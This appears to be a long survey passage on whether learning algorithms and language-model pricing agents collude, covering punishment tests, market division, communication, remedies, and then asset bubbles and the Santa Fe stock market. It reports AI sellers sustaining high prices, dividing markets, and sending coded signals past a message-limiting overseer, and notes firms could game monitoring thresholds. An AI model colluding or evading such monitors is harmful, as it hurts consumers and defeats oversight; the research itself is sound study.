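Learning errors can also make sellers move together. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling, and the pricing table shows how it works. While both sellers price high, each estimates that a high price earns about 10. One seller, experimenting occasionally, finds that the low price earns 15 and switches to it. The other's profit falls to 2, and it soon prices low too. Both now earn 6, and their estimates for the low price fall towards 6. They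 have seldom tried the high price since, so their estimates for it still mostly reflect what it earned when both charged it. Both return to the high price, and the cycle starts again.

The sellers' mistakes coincide because each one's profit depends on both prices, and neither seller is threatening the other. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the effect disappears if a seller updates its estimates for all its actions at the same speed.

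High prices can even result from luck. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, study sellers whose tables start with a zero in every cell. If two such sellers happen to price high in every round of their experimental phase, the high price gains a positive value in their tables while the low price stays at zero, so they price high forever. Chica and colleagues prove that sellers lock in a high price with positive probability and calculate a lower bound for that probability. The same argument works for the competitive price, so the price the sellers end up charging depends on their early experiments.

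Bichler and colleagues found another case with algorithms other than Q-learning. When sellers offered identical products, most of the algorithms they tested ended with prices near cost. But two sellers using UCB, which picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of profit, kept prices close to the ceiling for 10 million periods, even though UCB learns only from its own profits.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested it in their own market. When they took away the sellers' memory, the profit index was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. If poor learning had caused the high prices, they argue, it should have done so in these cases too. However, the index rose a little when they lowered the discount factor further, which does not fit this account. They attribute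 the rise to a side effect on the speed of learning.

The reply shows that memory and patience matter in their market, but not that the sellers use them to deter each other, because a seller with memory also has a much larger table to fill and can fill it badly.

### A second look at the forced price cut

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, stopped all learning and examined the finished tables. The original result held up. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in nearly every pair. Both sellers returned to their old behaviour in 98% of pairs, after about five periods on average.

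They then forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival reacted in much the same way, cutting its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 and then raising it again. Epivent and Lambin had reported this earlier. Punishing a price rise seems odd for a cartel member, because it benefits when its partner charges more. But a strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price can be rational, so this test alone does not settle the question.

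The return to high prices is also weaker evidence of collusion than it seems. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so these pairs would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the sellers could restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared their pairs with tables of random numbers, which also returned to their starting prices 70% of the time, though they took 14 periods, compared with five for the pairs.

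Next, they gave each trained seller an opponent that actually followed a grim trigger and began with a high price. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it and lost the high price for good. A hand-written punishment rule fitted into the table and worked as intended, so the table's size was not the obstacle.

The most important test is whether a seller can profit by cheating. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a cheater can continue for longer than one period. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each partner's fixed strategy, and it raised profits by 17.5% on average. Sellers rarely visit most states during training, so their responses in those states are close to arbitrary, and a rival that knows their strategies can look for a profitable sequence of moves through them.

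This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that both sellers were playing a best response in about half of their sessions and that the average seller gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 0.2% measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old strategy, while their own figure measures the gain from a whole new plan. The gain also depends on training. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to give a reliable figure, but 10.4% is still far above 0.2%.

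A real seller could find that plan only with a copy of its rival's table, so this is a severe test. The Q-learners' retaliation makes the simplest kind of cheating unprofitable. Other kinds are profitable despite the retaliation, and the Q-learners avoid them only because they have never discovered them.

Some of the retaliation may not be punishment, because in this market a seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when its rival does. By the demand formula, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.78 is about 1.61, and the most profitable reply to 1.62 is about 1.54. A short-sighted seller would respond to the cut in the earlier example by lowering its price by 0.07. The Q-learner lowered its price by 0.24, but it had been charging much more than its most profitable reply, and it ended up at about the same price of 1.54.

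The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) calls such a reaction non-costly punishment, because it is in the punisher's immediate interest, and notes that it also occurs in most markets that are fully competitive. In such cases, the clearer sign of collusion is that sellers don't make a price cut that would obviously raise their profits in the short run.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, measured how much of a rival's apparent punishment of a price cut is just the ordinary reaction of a short-sighted seller. After a forced cut, they calculated what a short-sighted seller would have done in the rival's place and subtracted it from the rival's actual response. Where the rival could detect the cut, the ordinary reaction accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in three of their four conditions, and for more than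 all of it in the fourth.

Arslan and colleagues also tested sellers whose prices were set by a Q-learning table. In half of the conditions, the sellers could not see what their rivals charged, so they could not punish a price cut. Some sellers kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one at random every so often. Among sellers who could not see their rivals' prices, the profit index averaged 0.53 for those with a permanent partner and 0.23 for those whose partners changed. Their average prices were 1.66 and 1.58, respectively. For the permanent pairs, in 80% of the situations tested, a moderate price cut would have raised a seller's profit immediately and drawn no response.

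These permanent partners are a clear case of high prices that nobody enforces. Arslan and colleagues suspect the cause is spontaneous coupling, since two sellers who keep meeting learn from the same series of prices. The evidence for this is mixed, as only about half of the predictions they derived from it had the right direction.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer replaced the sellers' Q-tables in Calvano and colleagues' market with GPT-4 and the routine described earlier. Their prompts did not mention coordination. Prices rose above the Nash level within a few dozen periods, whereas Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands to settle. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt affected how far prices rose.

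Fish and colleagues suspected punishment for two main reasons. A seller's price tended to follow its rival's price from the period before, so when one seller cut its price, the other tended to charge less in the next period. The sellers also expressed concern about price wars in their notes, and planting such concern in the notes had raised prices in the earlier test.

Neither finding proves that the sellers punish each other. Tit-for-tat makes a seller's price follow its rival's, but so does a short-sighted best reply or a habit of pricing close to competitors. The planted notes show that fear of a price war can keep a seller's price up, but the seller may fear a price war that its rival would never start.

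Later models write about cooperation more often than they retaliate against undercutting. Lee counted words in the notes of cheap models from four companies. Gemini's notes used some form of "cooperate" or "coordinate" in 53% of periods and some form of "collude" in 23%, and Claude's figures were similar. In the first 30 periods, both models lowered their price after about half of all new undercuts. After that, all four models did so only 18 to 31% of the time. But Lee counted undercuts as small as one cent, and a seller that ignores those may well respond to a large one. A researcher has to force a large cut to find out.

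### An audit for punishment

A full test of this kind could have four parts:

- **Cloned markets.** The researcher copies a running market and forces one seller to cut its price in one of the copies, as Arslan and colleagues did. Everything else is the same, so a difference in how the rival behaves comes from the cut. A language model's replies vary from one call to the next, so each copy would have to run many times.
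- **Controls that cannot collude.** The researcher runs the same test on sellers for which collusion is impossible, such as short-sighted ones. If these sellers also seem to punish, the test is picking up something else.
- **A change of currency unit.** Multiplying all amounts by the same number leaves the incentives as they were, so a strategic response should survive it. A response that changes probably depends on how the model handles particular numbers.
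- **Known punishers.** The researcher includes sellers that punish by design, to check that the test detects punishment when it is there.

A good test would also use forced cuts of several sizes, because the size affects how strong the response looks. In the example from Calvano and colleagues, the rival lowered its price by 0.24 after a cut of 0.16, or about 1.5 times the cut, while a short-sighted seller would have lowered its price by only about 0.4 times the cut. But the rival lowered its price by about the same amount after every cut, so the ratio would be lower after a larger one. Even a strong response would not show that the seller deters the more elaborate forms of cheating that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

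The result could also depend on a model's training partners. A model trained against tit-for-tat might learn not to undercut but never learn to punish undercutting, because a tit-for-tat partner never undercuts first. A partner that sometimes did would give the model chances to respond.

A seller can thus learn to avoid cutting its price because it expects punishment without learning to punish a rival's cuts, and collusion requires both. Two sellers that had each learned only the first could hold a high price for a long time, each wrongly expecting the other to retaliate against a cut.

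### Whether the mechanism matters

The price matters more to buyers than the mechanism behind it. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, a price of 1.78 is about 21% above the Nash price, whether the sellers enforce it or just fail to compete. A regulator who waits for proof of punishment would also miss the sellers of Arslan and colleagues, who kept prices up although they could not see each other's prices.

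The mechanism matters because different causes need different remedies. If sellers learn too little from each sale, like those studied by Asker and colleagues, better feedback can lower prices. Better feedback would do less against sellers that understand the market well and expect retaliation. Hiding rivals' prices makes direct retaliation impossible, but prices still rose among permanent partners in the study by Arslan and colleagues.

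Another possible remedy is to pair sellers with new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from separate training runs, with learning switched off, an index of their prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so the high prices had depended on the particular pair. The remedy may not last, though, if the sellers keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues did the same with learning switched on, a profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, but the new pairs then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

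The mechanism behind a high price also affects how long it is likely to last. If nobody enforces the price, a firm that installs a better algorithm can undercut its rivals and keep the profit, as the best-response seller did among IBM's derivative followers. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop algorithms that miss large profits, which would make spurious collusion temporary. But firms would have to notice the missed profits, and a firm already earning more than the competitive profit has little reason to suspect that its software is making a mistake.

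A practical compromise is to check whether a seller could gain by changing its price, given how its rivals actually behave. If it could, the seller is missing an opportunity and the high price is not an equilibrium. If it could not gain because its rivals would retaliate, the sellers are colluding in the economist's sense. Arslan and colleagues found that this check would flag most of the high prices in their hidden-price markets, where a search for punishment finds nothing. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they cannot do with a human manager.

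Such a check is especially useful for language models, because they can miss the competitive price for reasons unrelated to their rivals. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the newer models deviated from that price in a double auction, where they had trouble completing good trades.

Lee's markets of four sellers contain more extreme cases. Sellers that ran on GPT-5-nano drifted to an average price of 2.62, although even a cartel would not want to charge more than the monopoly price of 2.05. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers, so the price followed whoever had moved last. In four of 20 markets run by Gemini, all the sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they happened to open with. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. But each earned about 0.034 per period, less than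 half of what it would have earned under competition. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.79 on its own would have earned about 0.54 in that period, 16 times as much.

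## When collusion between agents holds and when it breaks

A collusive price lasts as long as no seller finds it worthwhile to undercut. Oligopoly theory, the economics of markets with few sellers, predicts that this depends on how patient the sellers are, what they can see, how many there are, how alike they are, whether they can talk, and the rules of the market. Experimenters usually change one of these conditions and measure prices or profits. Few test whether sellers punish undercutting, so "collusion" in their results often means only a lasting high price.

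In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues (2026) tested several of the conditions using sellers that ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
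| Language model against Q-learner | 2 to 8% |
| Large model with small model | 21% |
| Three sellers | 36% |
| Four sellers | 11% |
| Five sellers | 3% |

A run ended early if prices met a preset test for sustained collusion. The figures are therefore a better measure of how readily collusion starts than of how long it lasts. Lee instead ran every market for its full 200 periods, because some markets in a pilot had changed course late.

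### Patience

In the pricing table, a grim trigger deters undercutting only if a seller gives the next round a weight of at least 5/9. If the sellers know which round is the last, collusion should fail however patient they are. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so both sellers cut their prices then. Because they will do so whatever happens earlier, the threat of low prices in the last round can't deter a cut in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore usually hide the number of rounds from the agents.

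Keppo and colleagues' results mostly fit the theory. Two short-sighted sellers charged about the competitive price, and two patient ones charged 22% more. The mixed pair charged 10% more, although a short-sighted seller should ignore any threat. This may be because a patient seller can lead a short-sighted one to raise its price without threatening it. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for example, the most profitable reply to a high price is well above the Nash price.

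In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against a rival programmed to cheat by undercutting. They varied the model's patience by rewarding it either for current profits alone or for later profits as well. They then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and measured prices on an index that is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. In their main run, the index was 1.16 for the patient model and 0.05 for the impatient one.

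Valuing later profits was not enough for collusion without a suitable training partner. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup that kept them near the Nash price, whether or not training gave them credit for later profits. Models trained against tit-for-tat learned to price high but never to punish. When Tran and Yu forced one of these models to cut its price, the other seller did not respond, and the cut was profitable.

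The models trained against the cheater responded by matching its price cut. This made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. In the runs that ended with high prices, sellers could still gain from cuts of up to 5%, but a 20% cut lost them money. Of nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished a forced price cut.

### Information

A seller cannot punish a price cut that it has not noticed. Suppose that in the pricing table, B sees A's prices one round late. A can then undercut for two rounds before B reacts, and the condition for honesty becomes

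$$10 \ge 15(1-\delta^2) + 6\delta^2, \qquad \delta \ge \sqrt{5/9} \approx 0.75$$

so A has to be more patient than before. If B never sees A's price, it has to guess from its own sales, and a bad week may mean that A cheated or that fewer customers came. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that sellers can still collude in this situation, but only by starting a price war now and then when nobody has cheated.

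Unequal access to data cut the price rise from 22% to 7% in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a larger fall than unequal patience caused. Other evidence on access to data is mixed. Arslan and colleagues' permanent partners kept prices up without seeing each other's prices, while Bichler and colleagues found that some language-model sellers converged to the Nash price even though they could see their rivals' prices. These sellers worked from summaries of past prices, which may have made it harder to coordinate. A summary can show that a rival's average price fell without showing who cut first, which a seller needs to know to punish the right act.

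### Number of sellers

More sellers make cheating more tempting. If $n$ sellers of an identical product share the monopoly profit $\pi$ equally, each earns $\pi/n$ per round. One that undercuts slightly takes all of $\pi$ once, and then earns nothing once the price has fallen to cost. Honesty pays if

$$\frac{\pi/n}{1-\delta} \ge \pi, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For collusion to hold when products are identical, sellers must give future profits a weight of at least 0.5 with two sellers, 0.67 with three, 0.75 with four and 0.8 with five. The required weight also rises with the number of sellers when products differ. Under the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues and Lee used, a grim trigger needs a weight of about 0.40 with two sellers and 0.56 with four.

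Learning algorithms collude slightly less when there are more sellers, as expected. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), two sellers captured about 30% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and three captured about 25%. Adding the third seller also reduced the share of sessions in which no seller could gain by changing its strategy, from 36% to 30%.

Keppo and colleagues' results for four and five sellers also fit the theory, but three sellers raised prices more than two did. This may be partly because a third seller widens the gap between the Nash price and the monopoly price. In the kind of market used by Lee and by Calvano and colleagues, adding a third seller lowers the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.37 and raises the monopoly price from 1.93 to 2.00. A full cartel would therefore charge 31% more than the Nash price with two sellers and 46% more with three.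 By that measure, the rises of 22% with two sellers and 36% with three are about 70% and 80% of the maximum, a small difference with ten runs each.

Two sellers took 195 rounds to reach sustained collusion, three took 208 and four took 542, while five never reached it. A seller told to maximise long-run profit should be patient enough to sustain a cartel of five, so the larger groups probably failed because they could not settle on a price. Adding sellers does not always prevent collusion, though. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, four Gemini sellers all ended up at the price ceiling, while a group of three had kept cycling through prices.

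### Similarity

In theory, collusion could either hold or break when the sellers differ. Sellers that think alike can guess each other's reactions and may settle on the same price without discussing it. But sellers that differ can also settle on a price if one tends to lead and the others to follow.

Lee compared markets where all four sellers ran on the same model with markets that mixed models. This table gives some of the results, using the profit index that is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In each mixed market shown, two sellers ran on one model and two on another.

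| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of the same models in markets of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Across all the mixed markets, the index was 0.31, not significantly different from the 0.40 for single-model markets. Lee attributes the pattern to opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped reacting, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. Once Lee allows for the number of comparisons, the individual differences are weak evidence, except for the market with all four models.

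Price leaders earned less than their followers. In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87 and Gemini only 0.59. The theory of price leadership predicts this, because followers take customers from the leader while relying on it to keep the general price up. The arrangement can last because the leader still earns more than it would under competition.

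A leader and a follower probably also explain why Keppo and colleagues' large and small models reached 21%, almost the same as two equal ones. The large model anchored the price and the small one followed. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, language models led much simpler sellers that were programmed to undercut. The models soon posted high prices, and the sellers responded to those instead of driving the price to cost. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five language-model firms of different sizes chose how much to produce. The larger firms held back output, and the smallest expanded to profit from the high price. Q-learners are worse followers because they keep trying random prices for a long time, which may be why Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs of algorithms stayed close to competition.

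Differences in cost can even help agents collude, by giving them a way to divide the market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) simulated two firms that could each make two products, one for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for the rival. The firms chose quantities for 50 rounds without exchanging messages or knowing when the game would end. The price of each product was 100 minus half its total quantity.

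At the Nash equilibrium, both firms make both products and each earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to produce, each earns 1,800. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and consumers' gains fell to 73% of the competitive level. Several of the other five models also divided the market, and GPT-4.1 still did so in a run where the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

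Lin and colleagues point out that a firm never returned to a product it had given up, although by their formula one round of re-entry would have earned it an extra 200. They infer that the firms expected retaliation. But nobody forced a firm to re-enter to see whether its rivals would retaliate, so habit could explain the result equally well.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with newer models and graded market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Pairs of firms using different models averaged 3.2 and pairs using the same model averaged 3.0, so mixing models did not protect consumers here.

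### Communication

Messages between sellers do not change their profits, and a seller can break any promise it makes. In simple theory, therefore, talk cannot enforce a price. Talk can still help sellers choose one of the many prices they could sustain.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let five sellers send each other a message every round. The sellers' cost was $80 a unit, and five buyers valued a unit at $100. All ten agents ran on GPT-4.1, and each could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. The paper takes $90 as the competitive price, but supply and demand balance at any price between $80 and $100, so, as in Lotfi and colleagues' power market, a higher price does not by itself prove collusion.

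| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 |

When the sellers could exchange messages, their written plans showed more coordination, and their asking prices were higher and closer together. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the margins of error overlap after ten sessions per condition. The sellers held out for prices that buyers often refused, and messaging did not increase the sellers' profits. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade gives roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

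The overseer read the messages and could limit them to five characters. Some sellers then sent signs such as a downward arrow, but prices fell. Pressure from a fictional chief executive raised prices, even with the overseer present. The executive's message said that management scored sellers on their average price and would decommission those with poor margins. The price rise is therefore weak evidence of collusion, because a seller ignoring the others would also have asked for more.

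### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they treated sudden changes in how a station set its prices as signs of adoption.

In the 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised a station's margins, the difference between its price and its costs, by 9% on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

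Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software were simply better at judging what drivers would pay. The increase therefore seems to come from weaker competition. It appeared only when two stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs were reacting to each other.

A station may also adopt software because its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station. This method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time.

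The study cannot show why the margins rose. Two programs might punish undercutting, miss profitable price cuts, or follow a rule from the supplier that keeps prices high. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to force a price cut or inspect the software. The software also predates language-model sellers, so the 28% figure is not a forecast for them.

### Remedies

A platform such as an online marketplace can make undercutting more rewarding. Suppose it shows the cheaper seller in the pricing table to more customers, so that undercutting earns 20 instead of 15. The weight needed for a grim trigger then rises from 0.56 to (20 − 10)/(20 − 6), or 0.71. Very patient sellers could still collude, for instance by taking turns being the cheaper one.

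Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, examined such rules in theory and with learning algorithms. They found that the rules can help consumers even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In the simulations, however, the gains sometimes required rules that took past behaviour into account and treated sellers differently. Johnson and colleagues explain that these rules lowered prices by stopping the algorithms from rotating customers and splitting the profits.

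Telling language models not to collude is much easier, but the results conflict. Most of Keppo and colleagues' pairs priced near cost when given this instruction. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, a position paper by Riemer and colleagues (2026), reports that DeepSeek-R1 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market charged more with the instruction than without it. Their average price was 1.67 by default and 1.90 with the instruction, close to the monopoly price of 1.925. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not all the way to the Nash level.

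Both Keppo's and Riemer's teams used models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, so differences in set-up or wording probably matter, as wording did in Fish and colleagues' experiments. An instruction not to collude may also fail to address the cause of high prices, because a seller that follows a fixed markup or copies the prices around it may not classify this as collusion.

Firms can also tune prompts to make collusion more stable. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, refined sellers' prompts over three rounds of repeated markets. Sellers with the original prompt already charged more than the competitive price, but their prices were unsteady. The refined prompts made prices steadier and profits more even, and they also worked in markets that weren't used to refine them. A firm seeking profit could refine its prompts this way without writing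 the word "collude".

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with enforcement, in 90 runs each:

| Regime | Average grade, 0 to 4 | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rule | 1.82 | 5.6% |

With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the grade was 3.60 under the written ban and 2.93 with no rule. Under the enforced rule, a program monitored quantities and market shares. It issued a warning at the first sign of market division, then imposed fines that rose from 35% of the firm's profit to 75% and 100%, and it could suspend the firm for several rounds. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the products is worth an extra 356 a round, but a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a firm that expects the fine every round does better by competing.

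Enforcement improved the outcome for all six combinations of models. But the program fined firms for much the same patterns that the researchers used to grade the result. A firm could avoid both the fines and a poor grade by making a little of each product and limiting its total output. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

Garra tried two other measures against high prices. One deducted from each seller's profit the damages that a colluding firm could expect to pay, which brought prices close to the Nash level. The other added an active new competitor that entered at random, and prices fell below the Nash level for a market with such an entrant. Neither measure required the sellers to recognise that they were colluding.

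## Bubbles, herding and the need for different traders

Unlike the goods in the earlier markets, a share can be resold. The price a buyer should pay therefore depends partly on what others will pay later, which makes bubbles possible.

A bubble is a long spell in which the price of an asset stays well above its fundamental value, the value of the payments that its owner can expect. On a real exchange nobody knows the fundamental value for certain, so people can argue for years about whether a high price was a bubble. In a laboratory the experimenter sets the payments. In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had nine people trade a share over 15 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 12 cents per period and $1.80 at the end, so its value in period $t$ was

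$$V_t = 0.12\,(16-t) + 1.80$$

The fair price falls from $3.60 in the first period to $1.92 in the last, so a price that stays at $3.60 is 88% too high by the end.

Duffy and Ünver (2004) note in *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* that most experimenters have no exact rule for how high a price must go to count as a bubble. The exception they mention is Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux, who required five consecutive periods in which the median price was about 14% or more above the fundamental value, or the average price was at least two standard deviations above it.

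Herding and correlated error can both push many traders in the same direction. Traders herd when they copy each other, for example by buying because others are buying. Their errors are correlated when they share a flaw that would lead each of them to make the same mistake alone. Suppose 20 traders all bid 20 for a share worth 14. They are herding if one of them misread the instructions and the rest followed, but the error is correlated if all of them misread the instructions in the same way. A researcher can tell which happened by giving each trader the instructions in isolation.

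People often use "herding" both for traders copying each other and for traders acting alike without copying. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, language-model agents looked up documents and then traded cryptocurrencies on historical data, without communicating. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when no two agents read the same documents and 0.41 when they all read the same ones. No agent copied another, so this is correlated behaviour rather than herding in the sense used here.

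### The bar that defeats every forecast

Traders who all think alike can all be wrong even if their reasoning is sound. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, illustrated this with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is fun if 60 or fewer come and unpleasant otherwise, so people go only if they forecast 60 or fewer.

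No shared forecast can come true, because all 100 people go to the bar if they all expect 60 or fewer to be there, and nobody goes if they all expect more.

Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their own rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60. Arthur's explanation, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022), is that if 70% of the rules forecast more than 60 for a while, only about 30 people would come. Those rules would have been wrong, so people would switch to ones that had forecast about 30, and more of them would return to the bar.

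Arthur concluded that the problem has no deductive solution. Zambrano (2004) qualified this by treating the bar as a game and showing that Arthur's method produces attendance much like that in the game's Nash equilibria, in which people choose partly at random. For example, if each of the 100 people went with a probability of 0.6, attendance would average 60 but typically be about five above or below that, and the bar would be too full nearly half the time. Equilibrium theory can therefore describe the pattern of attendance, and Arthur's rules explain how people could produce it without ever calculating an equilibrium.

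A share price responds to forecasts in the opposite way. In the simplest model in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* by Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), traders bid the price to the average of what they expect from the share next period, discounted by the interest rate $r$:

$$p_t = \frac{\text{expected dividend} + \text{expected next price}}{1+r}$$

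With a dividend of 0.70 and an interest rate of 5%, the fundamental value is 14. If everyone expects a price of 20, today's price will be 20.70/1.05, or about 19.71. The shared forecast is 6 above the fundamental value, yet it misses the actual price by only about 0.29. If everyone then expects the latest price to continue, the excess shrinks by only about 5% per period and takes about 14 periods to halve, whereas a shared error about the bar lasts one evening.

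### A stock market of evolving rules

Arthur and colleagues built the Santa Fe artificial stock market to find out whether traders who learn from experience would settle on correct forecasts or keep reacting to each other's expectations. Its 25 traders divided their money between a share with a fluctuating dividend and a bond with fixed interest.

Each trader held 100 forecasting rules, each with a condition and a forecast, such as "If the price is above its average over the last five periods, next period's price plus dividend will be 2% higher than today's." Conditions could use any of 12 yes-or-no facts about the market. Six compared the price with the dividend, and four compared it with its own past averages, as traders who follow trends do. The last two, one always "yes" and the other always "no", were useless for forecasting and served as a control.

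The market repeats four steps:

1. The program announces the dividend, and each trader picks out the rules whose conditions fit the present market.
2. The trader combines the forecasts of the most accurate of these rules. It wants more shares if the forecast is high relative to the price and if the rules have been reliable.
3. The program sets the price at which the traders want exactly the number of shares that exist.
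4. In the next period, each trader updates the accuracy of its rules.

A genetic algorithm occasionally replaces a trader's worst rules with altered copies of other rules or combinations of two of them. Arthur and colleagues compared two speeds of replacement, running each 25 times for 250,000 periods.

| | Slow revision | Faster revision |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm runs every | 1,000 periods | 250 periods |
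| Price | close to the correct forecast | temporary bubbles and crashes |
| Rules that use past price trends | fade away | spread and persist |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |

When traders revise their forecasting rules slowly, most of them forecast almost correctly, so the price is nearly right and any odd rule proves inaccurate. When they revise faster, enough odd rules appear at the same time to reinforce one another. For example, if several traders expect a rising price to keep rising, they buy, which pushes the price up and makes their rules look accurate.

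Calm and turbulent prices differed only slightly. The standard deviation of returns was 2.10 at both speeds of revision, and the two price series look nearly alike on a graph, so Arthur and colleagues plotted twice the difference between them to make the bubbles easy to see. Extreme returns were somewhat more common with faster revision, as they are on real exchanges.

Critics have questioned what produced the trend-following. Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, found that the step that altered rules was biased towards adding conditions, whether or not they helped. The bias adds more conditions when the algorithm runs more often, which can look like the spread of trend-following. In the corrected version, traders always learned to ignore the 12 facts, although the price series still shifted towards the more complex pattern.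 The evidence that trend-following emerged is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the speed of learning affects prices.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, objects that the Santa Fe model has too many components, including evolution, learning and the trading mechanism, for anyone to trace an effect to its cause. The model's resemblance to real markets does not identify the cause either, because, according to Choi and Choi's *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets* (2026), many different mechanisms can reproduce the same statistical patterns. They add that the Santa Fe team meant to show how traders of limited rationality could produce realistic prices, rather than to predict prices.

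### Bubbles with almost no reasoning

When people traded in Smith, Suchanek and Williams's laboratory market, the price started below the fundamental value, rose far above it, and often crashed near the end. Possible psychological explanations include overconfidence and the hope of selling to a "greater fool" at a still higher price.

Duffy and Ünver produced the same shape with traders only slightly more sophisticated than Gode and Sunder's random ones. Each trader acts five times per period. The program randomly makes it a buyer or a seller, with even odds at first and a growing chance of selling later. The trader then quotes a weighted average of last period's average price (about 85%) and a random number between zero and roughly four times the share's fundamental value (about 15%). It can't spend money or sell shares it doesn't have, but it can pay more than the fundamental value.

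The first period has no past price, so the program uses zero. The random number averages about $7.35, and 15% of that gives an average quote of about $1.12, far below the fundamental value of $3.60. In the second period, the average quote is already about $2.03, since most of the first period's price carries over and the random part adds another dollar. The price keeps climbing because the random number averages about twice the fundamental value. Later the fundamental value falls, sellers outnumber buyers, and the price starts to fall.

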